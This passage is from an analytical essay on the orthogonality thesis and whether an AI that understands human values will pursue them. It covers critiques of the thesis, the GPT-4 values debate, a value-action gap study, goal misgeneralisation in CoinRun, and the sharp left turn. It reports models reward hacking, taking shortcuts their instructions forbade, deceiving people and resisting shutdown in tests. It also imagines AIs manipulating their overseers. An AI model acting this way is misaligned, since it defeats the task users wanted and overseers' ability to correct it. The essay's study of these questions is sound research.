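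But this way of avoiding Lewis's proof does not help the four-premise argument. If "good" means "I approve", a paperclip maximiser is correct when it calls more paperclips good, and learning more about the world would not show that it was wrong. Hájek and Pettit also discuss a theory that is more useful here, on which goodness is the same for everyone but the right act for an agent is the one that brings about the most expected goodness by that agent's *own probabilities*. The right act might then differ between two doctors who both want to save lives but have read different test results. This theory avoids Lewis's proof without making goodness a matter of taste. Hájek and Pettit do not argue that it is true, only that the proof can't rule it out.

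In another reply, *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) suggests that rational people want things as much as they expect them to be good, which depends on how good each possible outcome would be and not only on the chance that the result is good. This fits decision theory, and Broome thinks Humeans should accept it too. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject the rule that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest either switching to a version of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, or saying that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents. This second option would be awkward for an argument about superintelligence, since it would protect the link between belief and desire only in less than ideal agents.

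Campbell argues that the proof begs the question. He derives from the original formula that the probability of "A is good" must always equal the probability that something good happens, given A. If so, the table about Ann is wrong from the start, because it treats whether the library is good and whether the council builds it as separate facts that can combine in any way. He admits that Lewis could reply with some earlier results of his own, which seem to show that no claim's probability can always match a conditional probability. If they are correct, the formula fails for another reason, but Campbell considers them controversial.

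### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon have a different objection, to how the thesis is used in arguments about the risk of human extinction. In their reconstruction, the standard argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, like a human's but greater, while in the second it has Bostrom's sense of instrumental intelligence only. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

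They then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, they doubt the thesis, because people can reflect on their goals and a superintelligence should be able to as well. If it is instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would be dangerous. Go programs already play far better than any human, but they are harmless because they know nothing beyond the board. To threaten people, a program would have to realise that someone could switch it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent.

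Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. An adult playing chess with a small child widens the frame when he decides to lose on purpose, because the point of the game is for them both to enjoy it. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. If a Go program can widen the frame enough to think about electricity supplies and human psychology, they see no reason why it would stop before considering whether winning at Go matters.

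They illustrate the problem with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, listing four thoughts that the standard argument allows it to have and ten that the argument seems to rule out. These ten are less alike than they appear in the list. The table below takes one thought from the first group and three from the second, and shows what the program would need in order to accept each.

| Thought | What the program would need to accept it |
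|---|---|
| It cannot win if someone turns it off | Knowledge of what winning requires |
| Dominating the world may cause suffering | Knowledge of other people |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Evidence that inconsistency would cost it games |
| Some things are more important than its winning at Go | A standard of importance other than winning |

An excellent predictor could accept the first three thoughts without changing its goal. So the line Müller and Cannon call arbitrary isn't completely arbitrary, because more knowledge about the world is enough for some of these thoughts but not clearly enough for others. It might be enough for the last one too, if the four-premise argument is correct.

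Häggström replies that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no separate general kind of intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He is less sure how often it would. But it would judge any new goal by the one it already had, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill.

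The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. If the Tall Order is true, a superintelligence cannot have such a goal.

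He also disputes the idea that people change their goals because they are so intelligent. He argues that we often have only a vague idea of what we want, so we try out different aims and are easily influenced by others. His example of a single-minded person is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin, and few people would call that addict wise for knowing what he wants.

Häggström's account works best for an agent with one clear final goal. An agent with several vague and conflicting aims, as most people have, might change what it wants by thinking about how those aims fit together. But Müller and Cannon overstate the thesis when they say it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. An agent can think carefully about its goal and decide to keep it, as people with bad goals sometimes do.

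Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that to call something intelligent is both to describe and to evaluate it. Health is another such concept. Our reluctance to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent may therefore partly express our low opinion of its goal. This is a good reason to say which sense of the word one means, but it doesn't help us predict what the machine will do. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, even though they would not call it a superintelligence.

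### Values that develop with intelligence

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this objection without relying on moral truths. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), she questions the idea that a machine could first become superintelligent and then be given a goal. She says that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports this idea, and that intelligence, at least in people, is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self, and a social and cultural environment. She adds that belief in a pure intelligence, separate from all this, has led to many failed predictions in the history of AI. She thinks a generally intelligent system would more likely have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

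*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* offers an account of how this happened in living things. An organism dies unless it keeps repairing itself and finding energy, so things are good or bad for it depending on whether they help or threaten its survival. Natural selection would eventually remove animals that make poor choices, but an animal does better if it can reject a poor choice before the choice kills it. So animals evolved internal stand-ins for natural selection. An animal that spits out bitter berries, for example, avoids many poisons without learning about each one. Its values guide its choices long before it can reason about them.

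The same work argues that an intelligence without values would be overwhelmed by possibilities. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant in a situation without checking everything. A shopper might judge a product by criteria such as price, safety, beauty and reliability. With 24 criteria, each scored only "good" or "bad", there are already 2²⁴ combinations, or almost 17 million. If the criteria affect one another, the shopper can't score them separately and add up the results. According to the paper, no physical computer could work out a complete utility function for the real world. Language models can manage because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and these values help them focus on what is relevant. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

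This is a strong argument that an intelligent system needs some way to decide what deserves attention. But a sense of relevance can serve many final goals. A good chess player notices which moves matter without examining them all, and uses this ability to win. A thief looking for a way into a house and a householder locking up for the night both need to notice the unlocked window. A complete utility function for human welfare may be impossible to compute, but counting paperclips is easy. Predicting which plan will produce more paperclips is harder, but a system can do it roughly, as a company does when it chooses plans to increase profit.

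The paper also says that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the thesis doesn't apply. If the same model can work for one user who wants to sell insurance and another who wants to commit insurance fraud, its knowledge doesn't determine which aim it serves. The values it has absorbed may make it refuse the second user, but that depends on how strongly they influence its behaviour. The paper itself says that the real challenge is ensuring that language models apply the ethical values they have learned.

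Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from people's shared history. In a passage quoted in *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, he argues that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about loyalty, free-riders or its reputation, as an intelligent member of a social species might. He and Mitchell disagree about whether a machine could become generally intelligent without a history that had similar effects.

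Even if an AI system needed good values to become intelligent, it might not need them to stay intelligent. Someone might become a good accountant because she is honest and conscientious, and later use what she learned to hide a fraud. Upbringing can also produce bad values. Children who grow up among criminals may learn a great deal from them and also become loyal to the wrong people.

The argument from joint development counts against treating intelligence and goals as independent in practice. If they develop through the same process, knowing how a system became intelligent should tell us something about what it is likely to want. But the argument does not refute Bostrom's claim about possibility, because it does not show that no process could produce a highly intelligent mind with a bad or pointless final goal. Mitchell's claim that goals can't be easily inserted also concerns only what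 is practical, since inserting them could be difficult without being impossible.

Häggström describes a middle position, based on a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong. He imagines an AI's final goal changing as the AI reflects, and asks where it could stop. Almost any goal could be a stopping point if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only the goal that objective morality prescribes could be one if the Tall Order is right. In the middle position, there might be a limited number of stopping points, some good for people and some terrible, and the result would depend on the AI's starting goal. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a system's goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and they would need to find out which starting goals lead to good results before the system began to revise them.

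## Understanding what people want and wanting it

To give an AI system a good starting goal, developers have to find out what people value and get the system to act on it. Knowing what someone needs, saying so honestly when asked, and caring enough to act on it are three separate achievements. A furniture salesman may know that a customer can't afford the sofa she is looking at, admit it if her sister asks, and care enough to talk the customer out of buying it. But he could also know and keep quiet, or tell the sister the truth and still make the sale.

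A system represents what people value if its model of the world lets it predict what they would welcome or regret. If it can also state those values reliably on request, it helps with value specification, which means producing a usable function or description of which outcomes people count as good. It is moved by those values if its choices depend on them, so that it gives up another goal when the two conflict.

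The recommender could predict its users' regrets perfectly, and describe them when asked, while still maximising minutes watched. This is possible even if moral internalism is true, because predicting what people call good is not a moral judgement.

### A wish for a rescue

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates why specifying values looked so hard when programmers expected to do it by hand. A man in a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. He has a device that can bring about any outcome he defines, as long as it isn't too unlikely, but it doesn't understand English. He holds up her photograph and asks for the greatest distance between her and the centre of the building. The device fulfils the request by making the gas main explode, which throws her body high into the air.

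If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could go on adding exceptions, because he wants her to be alive, unhurt and not terrified, and he would accept the death of the family dog to save her but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes an entire human morality.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the story is about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much has to get into a machine's preferences. He objects to readers who take it to show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand us. The story doesn't show this, because the device in it understands nothing.

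### Too confused to be dangerous

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that disasters of this kind make no sense if the machine is intelligent. His main example is an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness that puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. We would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. Loosemore therefore finds it inconsistent to imagine a machine clever enough to be unstoppable that still believes benevolence could mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He had argued earlier that a machine this confused about an instruction would be confused about much else, including which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, and would never become powerful.

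In the 2014 paper, Loosemore adds that a capable machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. If the programmers told it that the drip was the result of such an error, it could carry on only by treating its own conclusions as beyond question, a policy he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". That would contradict its knowledge that it is fallible. He expects the machine to notice this and redesign itself so that many weak considerations shape each decision together, as he thinks they do in people. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the paper, he is slightly more cautious and calls the redesigned machine "(probably) safer".

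Rob Bensinger had answered the earlier argument in September 2013. He worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. People usually sum up his answer as "the genie knows but doesn't care". The machine need not be stupid or hate anyone. It may understand exactly what its programmers meant but have a goal that doesn't refer to that.

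The same answer applies to the argument from fallibility. Suppose the nanny's goal is to maximise the amount of dopamine in human brains. It can doubt its chemistry and its forecasts, and it will check both carefully. When the programmers protest that they never wanted the drip, it can agree and still go ahead, because what they wanted has no bearing on how to raise dopamine. Their protest would be strong evidence against the drip if the nanny's goal were to do what they intended. Loosemore's argument works for a machine with that goal, but it doesn't explain how a machine would come to have it.

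An AI can also be more intelligent than the part of it that defines its goal. In an exchange that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky imagines that engineers train a network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then build an AI that maximises the network's score. The AI finds that microscopic pictures of smiley faces also score highly, and covers the galaxy with them. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny picture from a human face. The AI could, but the network can't, and the AI's goal gives it no reason to correct the network.

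Loosemore's argument about checking is stronger. Engineers could require a machine to check its plans with them, but Yudkowsky worried that it might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them first if it has to ask before it acts. That depends on the rule it follows. A machine that maximises its programmers' satisfaction might well rewire them, but one that needs approval before doing anything would not be allowed to, since rewiring is itself an action. The right rule could therefore prevent the disaster, but somebody has to write it correctly before the machine is powerful enough to exploit a mistake.

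Bensinger argues more generally that a superintelligence could explain better than anyone what people mean by "do what I mean", but it won't exist yet when programmers need to consult it. They will still be writing the first version, which he calls the seed. Even if they told the seed to adopt good values once it was clever enough to understand them, they would still have to give it a way to recognise good values. If they described them slightly wrongly, the seed would turn itself into a system with the wrong values. That system would later understand exactly what the programmers had wanted, but it would have no reason to change its values.

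He also doubts that understanding instructions is an easy place to start. A machine may need to know most of what people value to grasp everything they mean by "be friendly". Improving software is a different skill from working out what humanity would want on reflection, and people are much better at the first. So an early AI might become good at improving its own programs and rapidly grow more powerful while still knowing little about ethics.

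Language models developed in a different order, which reopened the argument. They could discuss ethics sensibly while still poor at carrying out long projects alone.

### What GPT-4 could say about values

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make Bensinger, Yudkowsky and their colleague Nate Soares more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he thought that MIRI's older writings had described two problems and presented both as hard. The first was to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second was to build a machine that cares about maximising it. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said that this was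 a fairly realistic picture of AI, and that the first difficulty was everything Mickey's instruction left out.

Barnett's argument depends on the difference between having knowledge of human values and making it available. A machine that understands human values might still lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually does what its users intend even when their instructions are imprecise. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it is good or bad, and use the answers as a value function about as good as a human's judgment. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human welfare, or that the problem was completely solved.

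With such a model attached, the device in the story of the burning building could check whether the man would want each possible outcome. It would rule out the explosion and the fall from the window without anyone having to list the exceptions in advance.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. In his view, the machine's preferences have to capture all the complexity of human values, and getting that complexity into its predictions is the easy part. He compared GPT-4's abilities to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, a component that might be useful but whose absence was never the main obstacle. The comparison overstates his case, because physics rules out perpetual motion and nothing comparable is known to rule out a machine with good preferences.

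Bensinger asked how, specifically, a good grasp of language would solve part of the problem. One participant suggested making systems think out loud in text, so that people could read their reasoning. Another reply on MIRI's side was that a very short program could telephone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would think this brought us closer to a safe superintelligence. Defenders of Barnett's view answered that the stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow its plans as it makes them.

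Soares thought GPT-4 had passed the wrong test. It is easy to know that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but he said it is hard to identify aims that remain good when a very powerful system pursues them as hard as it can. He does not think people can do this directly either, so he does not think it is enough for a model to answer ethical questions as well as a person.

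Suppose a planner generates a million plans, of which 100 are excellent. A language model gives top marks to all 100, but also mistakenly gives them to one in a thousand of the others, or about 1,000 plans. It judges 99.9% of the plans correctly, and someone who asked it about a dozen plans would probably see no errors. But the planner picks from the roughly 1,100 plans with top marks, and only about 9% of those are excellent. The harder a system searches for plans that score well, the more it matters where the scoring is wrong.

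Barnett thought MIRI was now setting the standard too high, because in the story of the rescue the wish had to capture only the judgements of one ordinary man. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares replied that his argument didn't depend on such a difference, but he offered a loosely related prediction. If a next-generation model were trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect it to come up with the indirect approaches that researchers have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully.

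Both sides made concessions. Barnett accepted that getting a machine to care is a separate problem, which GPT-4 had not solved. Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4. Soares agreed that careful enough people could specify good aims indirectly, and he did not dispute that GPT-4 comes close to ordinary people at this. But he put the whole problem of choosing what to aim at below 20% of the difficulty of alignment, so he would have kept most of his pessimism even if it were fully solved.

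Barnett seems right that language models made it much easier to specify values for everyday situations than the older stories suggest. His argument is weaker for plans that a powerful system finds by searching, because the language model's rare mistakes matter most there. Neither side had shown whether GPT-4 was motivated by the values it could state. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another thought that current models do care to some extent, and that the difficulty had always been making much more powerful systems care robustly.

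### Learning the concepts first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since argued that the order in which models learn gives some reason for hope. His essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He points out that a model has to understand human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, because its initial training consists largely of human writing. He grants that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motives if the model already has those concepts when its motives form.

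Developers who want an honest model can train a system that already represents honesty. Evolution had no such advantage. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes, but our ancestors had no concept of genes, so it couldn't make them want to spread their genes as such. It gave them other desires instead, such as a taste for sweet food.

If Carlsmith is right, timing is less of a problem than Bensinger feared, because a modern chatbot already has some understanding when it gets its goals. But its developers still have to connect the concept of honesty to its behaviour, and they can't safely leave that to a system they don't yet trust. A system that understands honesty early could also use that understanding to deceive, just as a con artist needs to know how honest people behave.

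Carlsmith thinks the connection between understanding what people want and wanting it need not be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a machine that pursues a slightly wrong long-term goal with enormous power. Carlsmith would prefer to build systems that follow instructions and are strongly averse to certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. He thinks a model's aversion to harmful actions might be reliable enough for practical use, as image classifiers can be even though they make strange mistakes on pictures designed to fool them. He admits that a system with some other long-term goal might look for the nearest harmful action that its aversions don't cover.

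His main evidence is that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He complains that some people treat every alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat the lack of more incidents as evidence that it is easy. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that today's models have strange motives, and says relying on such motives in smarter-than-human systems would be extremely dangerous. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and says he speaks only for himself.

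### Stating a value and then choosing

If human concepts shape a model's motives, its choices should fit the values it states. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* with 56 values from a standard psychological theory, including equality, loyalty, wealth and social power. They placed each value in 132 settings, which combined 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, religion and health, for a total of 7,392 cases.

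For each case, they first asked a model how much it agreed with the value. In a separate task, they asked it to choose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. They averaged the answers over eight wordings of each question, then compared the results of the two tasks.

The study's main measure, the alignment rate, is what statisticians call an F1 score. Here it equals

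2B / (2B + M),

where B is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value both times, and M is the number of mismatches. Cases in which the model accepts the value both times don't count at all, although the models accept most values. The rates below are averages over the 12 countries.

| Model | Alignment rate | Mismatches | Accepted the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in favour of it |
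|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14.2% | 626 | 427 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.44 | 14.7% | 802 | 284 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 15.0% | 903 | 203 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15.5% | 415 | 729 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.46 | 16.1% | 497 | 695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 0.51 | 16.3% | 789 | 413 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 | 19.2% | 36 | 1,385 |

Shen and colleagues call these gaps alarming. The two answers matched in 81% to 86% of cases, although the alignment rates look poor. Some matches would happen by chance. If a model accepted three quarters of the values in each task, two unrelated answers would still match 62.5% of the time. The alignment rates alone are also misleading about which of two models was more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o-mini but a much lower alignment rate, because it less often rejected a value both times.

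When Claude Sonnet 4's actions didn't match its stated values, it had usually endorsed a value and then chosen the action that went against it. GPT-3.5-turbo's mismatches were almost always the reverse, with the model rejecting a value and then choosing the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 was the newest model tested, but did no better than GPT-4o. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, clearly differed from the rest.

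Some of the mismatches may not be real conflicts. In one example, set in a workplace in India, a model said that it disagreed with social power but chose an action in which the speaker makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Most managers do this, including many with no wish to dominate anyone. In another, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagreed with them, which a loyal member might also do. A language model wrote the actions, and when 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds reviewed a sample of 90, they judged 88% of the actions correct. Actions poorly matched to the values could therefore explain much of a mismatch rate of about 15%.

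Few of the conflicts looked dangerous. One of the researchers sorted 7,106 of them by the risk they might indicate, and the listed risks add up to 480 cases, or about 7%, including 334 of possible discrimination.

The larger limitation is that the model only picks between two sentences, so it gains nothing by going against a value and gives up nothing by following it. The test shows that a model's answers to one kind of question imperfectly predict its answers to another. This is a good reason not to predict behaviour from a questionnaire, but it is weak evidence about what motivates the model.

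### Breaking an explicit instruction

A better test gives the model something to gain by breaking a norm. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* describes four such scenarios, used to look for behaviour like reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. The first two are adapted from a chess test by Palisade and a set of research tasks by METR, two organisations that test AI systems. The other two concern a model's own shutdown.

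Of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 did this by far the most, often even when its instructions ruled it out. OpenAI's older o1-preview came second. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 did it more than either the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the newer Opus 4, so newer models were not consistently better or worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the results, so its own good result warrants some caution. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the ranking is weak evidence about the models in use in late 2026.

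When the instructions forbid a shortcut, the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants, but it may still take the shortcut. It may not realise that the instruction covers the shortcut, like a pupil who has been told not to cheat and sees no harm in using last year's exam paper. It may lose track of the instruction during a long task, which would be a knowing-doing gap. Or it may give more weight to finishing the task than to following the instruction, perhaps because of how developers trained it. The same doubt about the cause arose with the risky actions in the study by Tang et al.

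Researchers can partly separate these explanations. They can describe the shortcut to the model in a fresh conversation and ask whether a user would accept it. If the model answers no, it can represent and state the norm. They can also repeat the instruction just before the decision. The reminder should help a lot if the model had lost track of the instruction, but less if the model gives more weight to finishing the task.

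Critics of such tests call the scenarios contrived because researchers make cheating easy and honest success difficult or impossible. A model may treat an implausible scenario as a game, in which breaking a rule means little, or it may suspect a test and behave better than usual. These are good reasons not to use such scenarios to estimate how often models will cheat in ordinary work. But one clear case would show that understanding doesn't ensure good conduct, provided the model knew the norm, saw that it applied and broke it to get something else.

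Carlsmith accepts that models in tests have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but says they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as being helpful or completing the task. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model doing so for a strange long-term goal of its own, though he warns that this could change fast. On his reading, a model that deceives someone to finish a task gives too much weight to one thing people want and too little to another. This failure is less alien than the dopamine drip, though that doesn't help the person being deceived.

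Another difficulty is that researchers often infer a model's motives from its written reasoning. This text can influence what the model does, as it did in the maze experiment, but it may leave out other influences on the decision, and a model could write down a respectable reason that had no effect on it. The text can also be hard to interpret. Carlsmith mentions reasoning that Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, recorded with OpenAI. It gives him the impression of a strange, alien mind, but he considers it an open question how to interpret such records. Making systems think out loud, as one participant in the debate about GPT-4 suggested, therefore helps only to the extent that people can understand the text and it reflects why the system acts as it does.

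Researchers can learn more about a model's motives by changing one feature of the situation at a time. If the model takes a forbidden shortcut only when doing so raises its score, the score is part of the cause, whatever reason the model gives.

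## How training shapes knowledge and goals differently

Developers train a network by adjusting it whenever its output fails to match the data or earns too little reward. False beliefs tend to cause such failures, so training tends to remove them. But a wrong goal may not cause any, because an agent can earn full reward while pursuing it. For example, a pupil who loves history and one who only wants to please her teacher may write equally good essays, and marking those essays won't make the second pupil love history.

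Yudkowsky described this asymmetry in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which is quoted at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate. When a system has a false belief, he wrote, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits all the training cases, even if pursuing that goal elsewhere would be a disaster.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

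Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters θ to increase the expected total reward

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

where each r is the reward at one step. Suppose the designers intend the reward R, but another reward R′ gives the same number at every step of every episode that can occur in training. Then J is the same under R and R′ for every value of θ, and so is the direction in which training changes θ. Training for R and training for R′ therefore produce the same network. If R and R′ differ in some new situation, the training rewards contain no information about which one the network should follow there.

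In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues created such a case in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

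After training the agent, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

The agent kept its skill in the new levels because training had constantly tested that skill. When the agent misjudged a jump, it could die before reaching the coin, and the lost reward corrected its jumping. But it lost no reward by ignoring the coin as long as it was heading for the end of the level. If the designers had wanted an agent that runs to the end, and had rewarded it with 10 points for arriving, the same training could have produced the same agent, and they would have been pleased with how it did in the new levels.

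Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study that repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent, the actor and the critic, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chooses the moves. The critic predicts future reward, and training uses its predictions to improve the actor. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114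 times it got there.

In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, the game had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent treated the instrumental goal of collecting keys as a final one. It still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

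"Keep moving right" could be a habit rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing two explanations of an agent's path: that it is heading for a target, or that it is following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went to where its target used to be. The probability was about 7% for an agent that got stuck after they moved its starting point. The method is impractical for large environments, so in CoinRun the only evidence for a goal is that the agent reliably and skilfully gets to the same kind of place.

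More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent pursued the coin much more often once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. But these researchers knew which two goals they had to separate. A developer who wants a system to care about its users' welfare would have to think of everything that usually accompanies welfare in training, such as praise, and include cases that separate each of those things from welfare.

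CoinRun is also a poor model of a system with broad knowledge, because nobody could tell the agent what the coin was for. A developer can explain the goal to a language model, which removes one source of ambiguity, though some models in the tests described earlier took shortcuts that their instructions forbade.

### Errors that cost nothing

Training can also leave false beliefs uncorrected. The network trained on orbits didn't have to learn the law of gravity to predict the planets' positions. So an error in a belief or a goal can survive training if it doesn't affect performance on the training cases.

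The difference between knowledge and goals is clearer when an agent keeps learning in new situations. Suppose an agent is pursuing a coin and wrongly believes that it can jump a wide pit. Failing the jump stops it from getting the coin, so it has a reason to correct the belief, as it would if it were trying to reach the wall. But an agent that tries to reach the wall and succeeds has no reason to start pursuing the coin, and only the people who wanted it to get the coin can see that something went wrong.

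Those people can supply the missing correction by retraining the agent or switching it off. Their complaints alone may be enough if the agent, unlike the nanny with the dopamine drip, already wants to do what they intended. The asymmetry therefore shows that correcting wrong goals takes either human effort or a suitable goal already in place, not that wrong goals must last.

### Does alignment or capability generalise further?

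*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) uses this asymmetry to predict what will happen as AI systems become more capable. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, and Soares thinks these lessons have a simple underlying structure, much as arithmetic does. Training therefore tends to pull systems towards general competence. In his account, the goal is a "free parameter" because nothing pulls it as strongly towards what people want.

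Soares expects that some system will eventually master fields far beyond its training, such as bioengineering. He calls this change the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's skills will carry over while its alignment fails. He illustrates this with a fictional team that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets its operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly, so the team concludes that alignment is easy. Once the AI becomes much more capable, its training against wishful thinking still works but its training to accept shutdown fails, because both wishful thinking and being shut down would spoil almost any plan.

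His main evidence is human evolution. As Carlsmith also points out, evolution gave people other desires instead of a wish to spread their genes. When people later became able to understand genes, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing their genes on.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that natural selection can't foresee problems or supervise anyone. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* tries to improve on it with a story about Ev, a minor god who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She gives them a taste for sweet food, tests them in the Africa of that time, and leaves. When she returns, they have invented ice cream and video games. They still have the drives she gave them, but their inventions have changed what those drives lead to. Ev couldn't have tested her design on ice cream because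 humans hadn't yet learned how to make it. AI developers can check on their systems much more often than Ev did, but a system that keeps inventing things could also put itself in situations they had never tested.

Beren Millidge argues for the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and gives five reasons:

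- The part of a system that scores outcomes is often a small addition to a much larger network, and developers spend little effort on it, yet it works well.
- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and usually do fine. Planning under uncertainty is harder.
- Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or failing to get it, and few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
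- Young children know what they want long before they are any good at getting it.

Millidge adds that human values are fairly simple to learn, because people discuss them constantly and a model picks them up along with everything else in its training text. On this view, a model's values can cover situations it couldn't yet bring about. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* gives a human example. Its writer doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one.

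Some of these reasons are better than others. Anyone can check a proof line by line with fixed rules, but no such rules exist for checking whether a new law will turn out well. Caution helps only if the system notices that it is unsure, but the critic in CoinRun confidently gave high values to the end of a level even when the coin was not there. Millidge himself warns that a system could find and exploit mistakes in the part that scores its actions.

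More importantly, most of his reasons concern the ability to recognise good outcomes, and that ability may not determine what a system pursues. He says he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts from trained habit rather than by planning. In CoinRun, that part didn't even follow the agent's own critic.

Soares states some of the predictions below directly. Those for Millidge mostly follow from his argument.

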